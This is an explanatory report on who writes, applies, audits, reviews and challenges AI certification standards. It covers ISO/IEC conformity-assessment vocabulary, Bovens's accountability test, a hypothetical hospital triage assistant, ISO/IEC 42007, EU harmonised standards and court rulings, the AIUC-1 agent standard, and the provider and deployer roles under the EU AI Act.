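# Roles in AI safety certification: who writes, applies, audits, reviews and challenges a standard

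## How certification works and which roles it needs

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Shoppers see it as a mark on a toy or a plug, and companies see it as a certificate that a customer wants before signing a contract. The requirements are set out in a standard, a document written so that someone can check whether they are met. Certification needs organisations to write the requirements, apply them, check the results and supervise the checkers.

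Certification came to AI later than to other fields. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by a group of academics, auditors and technology companies that the Toronto research institute helped set up, described a field with capable certification bodies but unproven standards and little demand from buyers. The European Union's AI Act already depends on a working certification market. Certification appeals to regulators because it provides independent evaluation without taking up scarce official staff. The group also found no agreed account of who is responsible for what in an AI supply chain, or of whom an auditor should approach to verify a given claim.

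### From requirement to certificate

The field takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish jointly. Its companion, ISO/IEC 17067, *Conformity assessment* (2025), is draft guidance that sets out the steps of an assessment in order. The final draft of that guidance was in its approval phase in June 2026.

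A children's bicycle helmet shows how the steps fit together. Suppose a standard limits the force on the head when the helmet falls onto a hard surface from a set height, and requires the strap to stay closed under a set pull. The manufacturer wants a certificate to show to shops, so it hires a certification body.

The certification body begins with selection, deciding which models and sizes the certificate will cover, how many helmets it needs and where to take them from. The manufacturer might hand over its best helmets, while helmets taken from a warehouse are closer to what customers will get. ISO/IEC therefore recommends that the rules state in advance who may take samples and how.

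The next step is to gather evidence, which ISO/IEC calls determination. A laboratory drops the helmets and records the force. An inspector may visit the factory to check whether the foam is consistent from day to day. The laboratory can already report a pass or a fail, but that result applies only to the helmets it tested.

Someone then reviews the evidence, checking whether the helmets matched the model on the application and whether the laboratory used the right requirements and followed the prescribed method. After the review, someone decides whether the evidence demonstrates that the helmet meets the requirements. ISO/IEC describes this decision as the defining activity of the process, though it allows one person to do both the review and the decision.

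If the answer is yes, the certification body issues a statement, such as a certificate or a mark that the manufacturer may print on the helmet. The laboratory dropped only ten helmets, but the statement covers every helmet of that model, including thousands that nobody tested. Extending the result to those helmets depends on an argument that the sample was representative and the factory consistent, and a reviewer can misjudge that argument even when every measurement is correct.

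The certificate would soon mean little if the manufacturer switched to cheaper foam a month later. To guard against this, the body carries out surveillance, repeating some of its checks at intervals, for example by buying helmets in shops without notice. If the helmets no longer meet the requirements, the body can suspend the certificate, which restricts it for a time, or withdraw it. Some certificates carry an expiry date instead. Surveillance costs money, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that the balance between assurance and cost can determine whether anyone uses a scheme. It advises making the checks strong enough to offset the manufacturer's incentive to stop meeting the requirements, and leaving out checks that add nothing.

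AI fits the pattern least well at this last step. A helmet changes little between the factory and the shop. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies of accountability in applications of large language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out that providers alter a model's weights, safety layers and built-in instructions after release, while the organisations using the model alter the documents it draws on. A regulator may therefore inspect one system while the public uses a different one the following week. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), a working draft on certification schemes for AI systems, left open how much a system can change before its certificate no longer applies. A note the drafters had written to themselves, beginning "Not sure how to tackle this", was the only text under the heading for patches and updates.

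### The official vocabulary

The general name for this work is conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC 17000 defines as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object may be a product, service, management system, person, organisation or claim. An assessment can also find that the requirements are not met. A requirement can be as precise as a force limit or as general as "safe to use", and general requirements leave more to the assessor's judgment. The ISO/IEC working draft on AI listed 25 properties that a scheme might cover, from accuracy to truthfulness. Its drafters conceded that they would probably have to drop any property they could not put into assessable terms.

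A certification scheme is the set of rules that describes the object being assessed, identifies the requirements and lays down the method. For helmets, the scheme sets how many to drop, which the standard leaves open. According to ISO/IEC, a scheme exists whenever someone carries out an assessment, even if nobody has written it down. The scheme owner is the person or organisation that develops and maintains the rules. It may be a government authority, a trade association or a certification body, and it need not have written the standard. A demanding standard under a lax scheme produces a weak certificate, and the buyer will usually see only the name of the standard. Tight rules make certificates comparable, but they can also narrow what the scheme covers and slow its improvement. Because AI changes so fast, the owner of an AI scheme will feel this tension more than most.

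ISO/IEC 17000 also sorts assessment activities by the interest of whoever performs them:

- A first-party activity is the work of the organisation that provides the object, or that is itself the object.
- A second-party activity is the work of someone with a user interest in the object, such as a purchaser.
- A third-party activity is the work of someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

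The labels depend on who controls the audit. If the helmet manufacturer brings in an outside consultant and directs the work, the consultant's audit is still a first-party activity. In this vocabulary, independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, while impartiality means objectivity about the outcome. A certification body that no manufacturer controls may still lack impartiality if it is anxious to keep a large customer.

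ISO/IEC 17000 lists consumer advocacy organisations, and regulators that apply consumer protection law, as examples of second parties because they represent user interests. It is less clear whether the definition covers people who never use a product but are affected by it, such as job applicants whom a screening program rejects. The ISO/IEC working draft on AI went further and counted anyone affected by the use of an AI system as having a user interest.

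Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that the object fulfils the requirements. It is called a declaration when the manufacturer attests to its own helmet and certification when a third party does so. Attestation by a customer has no special name. Accreditation is also a third-party attestation, but its object is always a body that performs assessments, such as a laboratory or a certification body. An accreditation body examines that body and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in particular tasks.

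So nobody can accredit a helmet or an AI model. An older, looser definition of accreditation would have fitted the certification of individual people equally well, according to a marked-up edition of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) that shows the changes since 2004. EU law is stricter still and allows only a national accreditation body to accredit, as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, records.

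### What it means to be accountable

Someone can be assigned a task without ever having to answer for it. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on European public administration, defines accountability narrowly enough to test, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

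Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include the possibility of consequences, and some think that reporting, debate and judgement are enough. Bovens includes it because without it the actor is merely supplying information. He defines consequences broadly, to include a ruined reputation as well as a fine, and allows for someone other than the forum to impose them. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can still expose a failing and leave parliament to press the minister.

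Several things that pass for accountability fail this test. A company that publishes a safety report is being transparent, but publishing does not oblige it to answer anyone's questions. A consumer group that comments on a draft standard takes part in making it, before there is any conduct to justify. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders and financial incentives that require no explanation from anyone. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later article by Bovens, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call the organisation to account. The mechanism is what matters in certification, because any company can claim the virtue.

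Responsibility for a task is the duty to carry it out. The technician who drops the helmets has that duty whether or not anyone looks at the results. The technician becomes accountable when a reviewer can ask for the raw readings, find them inadequate and refuse to rely on them. Bovens notes that French, German, Spanish and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of "accountability", which is awkward for documents that people apply around the world.

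Legal liability is exposure to compensation or punishment under the law, which is different from accountability. Courts are only one of the five kinds of accountability forum that Bovens describes; the others are political, administrative, professional and social. A certification body can lose its accreditation without owing anyone damages, and a manufacturer can settle a lawsuit and pay without explaining what went wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn of the second case that "liability without accountability is punishment without proof". A certificate does not settle the legal question either, since under ISO/IEC 17000 the assurance it conveys is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

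In the helmet example, two relations pass Bovens's test fairly easily. The manufacturer must satisfy the certification body or risk losing its certificate, and the certification body must satisfy the accreditation body or risk losing its accreditation. The family that bought the helmet has less power. Under the definitions in ISO/IEC's draft guidance, anyone may complain about a certification body and expect a response, but only the party under assessment may appeal, which means asking the body to reconsider its decision. A parent whose child's helmet cracked therefore cannot appeal against the certificate, although the manufacturer could have appealed against a refusal. The parent can take an unresolved complaint to the scheme owner, whose own rules determine what happens next. Bovens saw a similar weakness when public bodies report to citizens' panels and interest groups, which often have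 no power to judge them or impose consequences.

### Six roles

Certifying an AI system involves at least six roles. A standard maintainer writes, interprets, revises and withdraws the requirements. An implementer must make its AI system or its management practices meet them. Within the implementer, a policy owner is responsible for an internal safety policy and can change it. This may be one named person or a committee. An auditor gathers evidence and judges it against the requirements. A human reviewer checks a judgment before it takes effect. An affected-party advocate speaks for people whose interests the system affects, whether or not they use it.

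This list of six roles is analytical. No single standard or law contains all six, and one organisation may hold several of them. Official definitions of these roles for AI have been slow to appear. In the ISO/IEC working draft, the clause on roles and responsibilities was still a placeholder, and the drafters had not agreed what to call the company under assessment. They were considering "applicant", "client", "responsible party" and "vendor", and doubted that "client", the usual term in certification, would translate well into what they called "AI land".

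| Role | What it decides | What it must produce | To whom it answers | Nearest official term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard maintainer | What the requirements are and what they mean | Published requirements, interpretations and revisions | The members who vote on its drafts, and authorities that rely on the standard | Technical committee of a standards body |
| Implementer | How to meet the requirements | A conforming system or practice, with evidence | Certification body, customers, regulators and courts | Client, or provider of the object of assessment; provider or deployer in the EU AI Act |
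| Policy owner | What the internal policy demands and when to change it | A written policy and a record of changes and exceptions | The organisation's board or senior leadership | None exact; "top management" in management-system standards comes closest |
| Auditor | Whether the evidence shows that the object meets the requirements | Findings, with the evidence behind them | Whoever commissioned the audit; for a certification body, also its accreditation body and the scheme owner | Conformity assessment body |
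| Human reviewer | Whether a judgment may stand | A recorded approval, correction or refusal | The organisation that assigned the review | "Review" for evidence; "human oversight" for AI systems in use |
| Affected-party advocate | Which concerns to press, and where | Comments on drafts, evidence of harm, complaints | The people it speaks for | Interested party, or consumer advocacy organisation |

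The vocabulary of conformity assessment has no word for the policy owner, since it treats the organisation under assessment as a single party and leaves its internal arrangements to other standards. Its term "review" covers only part of the human reviewer's role. Certifying a helmet requires only a review of the evidence, because a helmet makes no recommendations. When an AI system scores or ranks people, someone may also have to check those scores or rankings while the system is running. The table leaves out scheme owners and accreditation bodies because they affect AI mainly through the standards and auditors they select or supervise.

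Software can do much of the work in the table, including parts of an audit, but people still hold the roles. When a tool alone performs an assessment activity, ISO/IEC's draft guidance treats the people or organisations that created it, or that are responsible for its use, as performing the activity indirectly. Regulation or a contract may determine which of them is treated this way.

### A hospital and its triage assistant

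In a hypothetical example of these roles, a hospital buys an assistant that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor. The vendor built the assistant on a general-purpose AI model that another company develops and updates. An outside certification body has certified the vendor.

A certificate for the vendor most likely concerns its management system, meaning how it sets objectives, assigns duties and handles risk. For AI, the relevant standard is ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate for the assistant itself would be a product certificate, which a certification body issues under different rules. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group found that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. The mistake would matter in an emergency department, because a vendor can have sound procedures for assessing risk and still sell an assistant that gives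 chest pain too low a priority.

Specialists disagree about how much weight a management-system certificate deserves. Some commenters on the ISO/IEC working draft would not rely on it, because the organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, and the results may fall short of what others would accept. Others wanted to combine it with product certification, while some replied that many product schemes already include management checks. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's group favoured the combination because tests of a product with many unknowns need support from evidence about how its maker manages risk. For a hospital, the combination looks like the stronger choice, provided the product certificate identifies the version the hospital uses.

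The ISO/IEC working draft lists what a certificate for an AI system can include, and the hospital could use the list as a set of questions. The list covers the scheme and its owner, the requirements and their dates, the exact system, the uses it is and is not intended for, the expiry date, and the accreditation status of the bodies that assessed the system. A certificate for the vendor's management system would not specify the exact AI system or its intended uses.

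In Chaturvedi and colleagues' terms, the company behind the general-purpose model is the provider, the vendor is an integrator and the hospital is a deployer. All three can change how the assistant ranks a patient, but the certification body has examined only the vendor. The model company can update the model, the vendor can rewrite the assistant's instructions, and the hospital can decide when nurses see the ranking and what they may do with it.

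## Standard maintainers: who writes, interprets and revises the requirements

The standard maintainer drafts, interprets and revises the requirements, and can withdraw them. The wording of a requirement determines whether the vendor of the triage assistant must retest it after a model update. Drafting attracts most of the attention, but a company that already holds a certificate has more at stake in later interpretations and editions, which can turn a pass into a fail without any change to its product.

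A well-drafted standard leaves less to interpret. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067, which gives guidance on certification schemes, recommends stating requirements as results, with limiting values and tolerances, in words that different certification bodies will apply in the same way. A companion guide, ISO/IEC 17007, covers drafting in detail. Its intended readers include standards developers who work outside ISO and IEC's own drafting rules, according to the Estonian standards body's page on the draft (EVS, *prEN ISO 17007*, 2024). Fairness and truthfulness have no obvious limiting value, so someone will have to interpret whatever the committee writes about them.

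### Scheme owners, regulators and laboratories

People often confuse the maintainer, who sets the drop height for a helmet test, with the scheme owner, who decides how many helmets to drop. Under ISO/IEC guidance, the scheme owner should monitor the standards it uses and, when a maintainer changes one, adjust the scheme and set rules for the changeover, such as a transition period.

Both roles can involve interpreting the standard. A scheme may include a procedure for clarifying ambiguous requirements, and ISO/IEC recommends that competent people write the explanations and that all interested parties have access to them. But two schemes that use the same standard could still publish different explanations, so a manufacturer could pass under one and fail under the other.

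A regulator can commission a standard without writing it. For example, it can require that helmets protect the head, ask a standards body for the technical details, and decide what legal advantage manufacturers gain by following the standard. The standards body's committee sets those details, such as the force limit.

A laboratory that maintains a test has the narrower job of calibrating the drop rig and keeping the method repeatable. ISO/IEC treats a test method as one part of an assessment and says the method cannot by itself show that a product meets its requirements. This division of labour is less stable in AI, where a test may be a set of questions that the laboratory replaces once they leak into training data or become too easy. If a standard requires a system to pass "the current version" of such a test, the laboratory raises or lowers the requirement whenever it changes the questions.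 It then does part of the standard maintainer's work, perhaps without the public comment and voting that a standards committee would need for the same change.

### ISO/IEC 42007 and the owners of AI schemes

ISO/IEC 42007, international guidance for people who design AI certification schemes, is still in draft. DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17067. A joint working group is writing it, with members from ISO and IEC's AI committee and ISO's conformity assessment committee, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN.

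The June 2024 working draft of ISO/IEC 42007 contained only a placeholder note for the clause on roles and responsibilities. According to the note, ISO/IEC's experts planned to copy the matching clause from the revised ISO/IEC 17067, adapt it to AI, and add material on ownership, operation, interested parties and liability.

The 2025 draft of 17067 roughly shows what they meant to import. Under it, a scheme owner should be a legal entity that can take full responsibility for the scheme's objectives, content and integrity. It should have insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities and enough money to keep the scheme running. It should give companies access on equal terms, although it may charge transparent fees. The scheme should also state whether anyone will recheck the certification bodies' work, and the owner may keep the timing secret so that those bodies stay careful. The draft separates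 a scheme's members, who help to develop or approve its rules, from participants, who only work under them, so an audit firm may have to apply rules that it had no part in making.

The 2024 working draft of 42007 was more specific about the choices that the owner of an AI scheme should make. It asked the owner to specify:

- the AI system or type of system under assessment, including its objectives, intended uses, inputs and outputs, and which properties and life-cycle stages the scheme covers;
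- how the depth of the assessment varies with risk;
- the requirements, with references to all relevant legislation in the places where the system will operate;
- the assessment activities, including sampling and test methods;
- who may carry out those activities, and what competence and impartiality they need;
- whether earlier results count, including tests that the applicant ran itself;
- the conditions for subcontracting, including who owns the resulting data;
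- the format, content and period of validity of the certificate, and the terms for using any mark.

The list covers the first certificate well but has little on what happens afterwards. Changes to the scheme, its periodic review, and its closure or transfer to a new owner each had only a heading and a note to borrow text from 17067. Under that text, an owner who wants to close a scheme should consider the original need for it, the views of interested parties, existing contracts and the validity of certificates already issued.

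The first item on the list is also incomplete. A follow-on proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, notes that 42007 does not define how to describe the system under assessment. Two schemes could both name the triage assistant and its version number, yet one might include the screen on which nurses see the ranking while the other covers only the software that produces it.

The project has moved slowly. The ballot on the committee draft opened on 20 November 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's project page (ISS, *ISO/IEC CD 42007*, 2025). ISO has since moved the text to the enquiry stage, at which its national members comment and vote. Germany's public enquiry closed on 3 November 2026. DAkkS expects publication in late 2027, so schemes that launch earlier will have only drafts of this guidance to work from. The enquiry draft has 24 pages and costs €76.70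 as a download, according to DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), and readers have to buy it to see what the clause on roles contains.

Scheme owners already face some outside scrutiny. ANAB, an American accreditation body, assesses whether a scheme is suitable, including its complaints and appeals processes and the competence and impartiality of the owner's staff. Maintainers of international standards answer mainly to their own members. Under the ISO/IEC Directives (in Metanorma's online copy), a technical management board considers appeals over decisions on committee drafts and enquiry drafts, along with matters of principle that national bodies raise. In Bovens's terms there is a forum, but a hospital or patients' group that objects to a requirement would normally have to persuade its national standards body to take up the matter.

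### Standards that the European Union commissions

European harmonised standards carry more legal weight than international ones. Under the AI Act, the European Commission sends a formal request to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Experts in their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) draft the standards, and national standards bodies vote on them. If the Commission is satisfied that a finished standard meets its request, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The first request, made in May 2023, covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

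Publication gives implementers a "presumption of conformity". The Act classes emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the vendor of the triage assistant must meet the Act's requirements on risk management. If the vendor follows a harmonised standard on that subject, the authorities must presume that it complies with those requirements, as far as the standard covers them. An authority can still find that the assistant falls short, but it must justify that finding. The vendor may instead prove compliance in some other way, which will probably cost more and be more open to dispute.

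A provider of certain biometric systems may assess its own system only if it applies harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it must go to an outside body. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the Act unless the European bodies adopt it and the Commission publishes the reference. Without those steps, a vendor could hold a 42001 certificate and still have to show that it meets all the Act's relevant requirements.

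JTC 21 has struggled to keep to the timetable. The Commission had asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, but the first draft to reach public enquiry, prEN 18286 on quality management, did so in October 2025. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied most of its high-risk obligations from 2 August 2026, so implementers faced legal duties without the standards meant to explain them. JTC 21 has no power to legislate, but its delay was one reason the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those duties until standards and other support were ready. The proposal set final dates of December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as triage and recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

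If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, the Commission can instead adopt "common specifications" that give the same presumption of conformity. It would then have to maintain the requirements itself, answering the questions and making the revisions that it normally leaves to engineers.

### AIUC-1, a standard with a private maintainer

A private company can work much faster. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a payment service. The standard's July 2026 release has 51 requirements in force, ranging from limits on an agent's access to data to guardrails against its misuse for chemical or biological attacks.

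In July 2026, AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and reproduced the whole standard in accompanying material. The text shows examples of routine maintenance. AIUC had merged a requirement on approving system changes into one on assigning accountability, and a requirement on transparency reports into a broader one on transparency policy. Both retired entries keep their old numbers and include a note referring readers to a public changelog, so an auditor reading an older report can find out where a requirement went.

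AIUC also built retesting into the standard. Five requirements call for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months for harmful answers, out-of-scope answers, customer-defined risks, invented information and unauthorised tool use. A full reassessment follows each year. This suits products that change monthly better than a certificate lasting several years, if buyers look at the results. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an analysis by a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly evidence because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

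The speed comes from concentrating the work in one company. AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance for the agents it certifies. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that wanted ratings paid for them. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company a reason to certify carefully, since it would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. That is a serious answer for losses that a policy covers, but a weaker one for harm that never leads to a claim, such as harm to a patient who waits too long and never learns that software set the order of the queue.

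AIUC acknowledges a commercial interest in outside assurance and told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgment. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". This sound advice also applies to AIUC. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a vendor can largely decide what the certificate covers.

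Other organisations have begun to back the standard. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit security organisation, added AIUC-1 certification to its public registry of providers. In October the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in a new assurance certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), a guide for accountants. The AICPA governs SOC 2, a widely used type of report on a service company's general controls.

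The partnership includes an established professional body, but AIUC-1 did not come from that body's standard-setting process. Each organisation had its own text before the partnership. A buyer who finds a requirement unclear will need to know which organisation wrote it and whether the other accepts its interpretation.

When a developer writes its own safety framework, it both maintains and implements the requirements, and the developer's internal policy owner decides what they mean. AIUC-1 is more independent in this respect, because AIUC's customers did not write it.

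### When two auditors read a requirement differently

Suppose the vendor lets the triage assistant order blood tests, which makes it an agent, and applies for an AIUC-1 certificate. Under the standard, the vendor must document which system changes need formal review or approval, and test those changes before deployment. The vendor lists changes to the assistant's instructions and tools but omits the model company's updates to the underlying model.

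One auditor passes the vendor because it made a list and followed it, but a second would fail it because the list omits the change most likely to alter how the assistant ranks patients. The requirement's wording supports both readings. AIUC's submission links the requirement to approving the choice of a model, but an update the model company releases on its own initiative is not clearly the vendor's choice.

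AIUC could settle this quickly, since it wrote the text and reviews the assessment materials before it issues a certificate. It would probably side with the stricter auditor. In the same submission, it recommended that banks consider reassessment when there is a new model version, although this was not a ruling on its own standard.

The route is longer under an accredited scheme for an ISO/IEC standard, where the certification body decides first. A vendor that fails can appeal to that body, then take an unresolved appeal to the scheme owner, which can publish an explanation for everyone. If the standard's wording is the problem, only the standards committee can change it.

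These routes bring strict readings to the maintainer's attention far more often than lenient ones, because vendors that fail have a reason to appeal. A vendor that passes on a lenient reading has no such reason, and the hospital has no right of appeal. Vendors can also choose their auditors, so lenient readings may spread without anyone having decided that they are correct. In its guidance, ISO/IEC asks scheme owners to review periodically whether bodies are applying a scheme consistently. For AI, owners would do well to give several auditors the same file and compare their conclusions, since appeals will rarely reveal lenient readings.

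If the requirement were in a European harmonised standard, the EU's Court of Justice could make the final decision on what it means. The Court established this in 2016 in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14). A builder had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors cracked when pyrite in the rock swelled. The rock was supposed to comply with an Irish standard that implemented a European harmonised standard. The Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard because the standard was part of EU law. Although a private body had written it, the Commission had initiated and monitored the work, and the standard gained its legal effect when the Commission published the reference to it.

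An explanation from JTC 21 would therefore help the two auditors but would not bind a court. To get a binding answer, someone would have to sue, and a national court would have to agree to refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. This would probably take more than a year, and the model would have changed again by then.

The judgment also limits what an implementer gains from following a standard. The Court held that the presumption in the construction products directive did not bind the Irish courts when deciding whether the rock was fit for its purpose under sale-of-goods law. By the same reasoning, the triage vendor could have the presumption of conformity under the AI Act and still lose a contract claim brought by the hospital.

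People need to see a requirement to argue about its meaning, but standards bodies earn part of their income by selling their texts. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal documents online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for access to four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards body's commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal (C-588/21 P). It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that people have an overriding interest in being able to read the law that affects them. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

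The ruling should help a patient or small vendor who wants to check a future harmonised standard on AI, but it does not cover international guidance such as 42007. The enquiry draft of 42007, which is meant to guide AI schemes worldwide, is behind a paywall, whereas AIUC, a private startup, posts its requirements in a public registry.

A certificate can remain in use for a time after the requirements are revised. If it carries the date of its requirements, as the 2024 draft of 42007 suggests, a certificate issued against a 2026 edition remains accurate about that edition after a new one appears. How long buyers and authorities keep accepting it depends on the transition period, which ISO/IEC leaves to the scheme owner. AIUC reassesses annually, so its certificates don't lag far behind a revision. In the EU, the Commission can let both the old and new editions of a harmonised standard give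 a presumption of conformity for a period before it withdraws the reference to the old one.

A new interpretation is harder to handle because the edition, and so the date on the certificate, stays the same. If AIUC sided with the stricter auditor, vendors that had passed under the more lenient reading would hold certificates that AIUC would no longer issue. In most cases, the fair course is to publish the interpretation and apply it from each vendor's next assessment. AIUC would have reason to act sooner on the triage assistant, because the hospital would otherwise be relying on an agent that can order blood tests, even though the vendor may never have tested its latest model.

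## Implementers: the organisations that must conform

Implementers may conform to a standard because a law requires it or because their customers insist. A helmet usually has one implementer, its manufacturer, while an AI product usually has several, such as the model company, the vendor and the hospital in the triage example. Each controls something that the others cannot easily inspect. For example, the vendor can test how the triage assistant ranks patients but has probably never seen the model company's training data.

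The ISO/IEC standards and the EU AI Act both divide implementers into roles, with different requirements for each role. The two sets of roles do not match, and "provider" has a different meaning in each.

### Roles under ISO/IEC 22989 and 42001

ISO/IEC 22989 sets out the terminology of AI, including the roles. Schellman's *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024), a guide from an American certification body, explains them with examples:

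- An AI producer designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services that use AI systems. OpenAI and Mistral AI are producers.
- An AI provider supplies products or services that use AI systems, whether it built the AI or bought it. Some providers run platforms on which other companies train models, while others sell finished products.
- An AI customer uses AI that another organisation supplies.
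- An AI partner supports a system without fully controlling its behaviour. A company that sells training data is one example.
- An AI subject is a person or group whose data the system processes or whom its results affect, such as a patient or a job applicant.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. The triage vendor is a customer of the model company and a provider to the hospital, and it is also a producer if it trains its own models.

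Under clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, an organisation must determine its role in relation to the AI systems it wants the certificate to cover. That role affects which of the standard's controls apply and whose point of view the organisation takes when assessing risks. Schellman advises a company that is both customer and provider to concentrate on its role as provider, since its own customers are usually the ones asking for the certificate. The audit would still cover the company's dealings with its model supplier, because one of the standard's control objectives concerns suppliers.

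That advice is practical, but it leaves much to the judgement of the organisation under assessment. A vendor that fine-tunes a model but describes itself only as a provider could leave the fine-tuning out of its risk assessment. An auditor would need to compare the role the vendor claims with the work its engineers do.

AI subjects have a role but no duties. Schellman treats them as interested parties rather than candidates for certification, and says an organisation should consider their concerns when it assesses the impact of its systems.

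### Roles under the AI Act

The Act assigns roles according to what an organisation does with a system and in whose name. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A company that commissions a system from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is therefore a provider. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. An importer is based in the EU and places on the market a system that bears the name of someone outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available.

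Under the Act, the vendor of the triage assistant is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The model company is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, which is subject to separate rules. The closest ISO/IEC term for the hospital is "customer". ISO/IEC's definition of a producer includes deploying a system, which the Act treats as the hospital's role. A contract that assigns a duty to "the provider" should state which definition it uses.

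activeMind.legal's *Article 16* lists the duties of providers of high-risk systems, and Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarises those of deployers. Articles 23 and 24 of the Act cover importers and distributors.

| Role | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Provider | Meet the requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; run a quality management system; keep documents and logs; complete the conformity assessment; sign an EU declaration of conformity; affix the CE marking; register the system; correct faults |
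| Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions for use; assign competent people to oversee the system; ensure the quality of the data it feeds in; monitor operation; suspend use and inform others when a risk appears |
| Importer | Check that the provider has completed the assessment, prepared the documents, affixed the marking and appointed a representative in the EU; hold back a system that it has reason to think does not conform |
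| Distributor | Check for the marking, the declaration and the instructions; hold back a system that it has reason to think does not conform |

Importers and distributors check that the provider has met its obligations, but neither has to test the system. Some deployers have further duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, and a public authority must comply with registration rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that an organisation can hold two roles at once. A hospital that built a triage tool for its own use would be both provider and deployer.

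These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them to fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

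### How a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 of the Act can turn a distributor, an importer, a deployer or any other third party into the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, gives three circumstances in which this happens:

1. The organisation puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A contract may still allocate the obligations differently.
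2. It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, with the result that the system becomes high-risk.

The third circumstance requires no technical change to the original system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), written for a think tank series that Apple, Microsoft and others supported, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat assistant and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Its status is less clear if personnel staff rank applicants themselves but ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' experience. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn a great many ordinary deployers into providers.

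The second circumstance depends on what counts as a "substantial modification". The Act defines it as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count.

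Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might regularly retrain the system on the past year's applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy between demographic groups. It might also lower the cut-off for the shortlist on a settings screen supplied by the vendor, which changes who gets an interview without changing the code. Whether such changes are substantial depends largely on what the original provider anticipated in the initial assessment, so the provider has some control over the answer. A broader assessment costs the provider more at the start but allows for more later changes, which saves its customers some of the cost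 of reassessment. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which modifications count as substantial.

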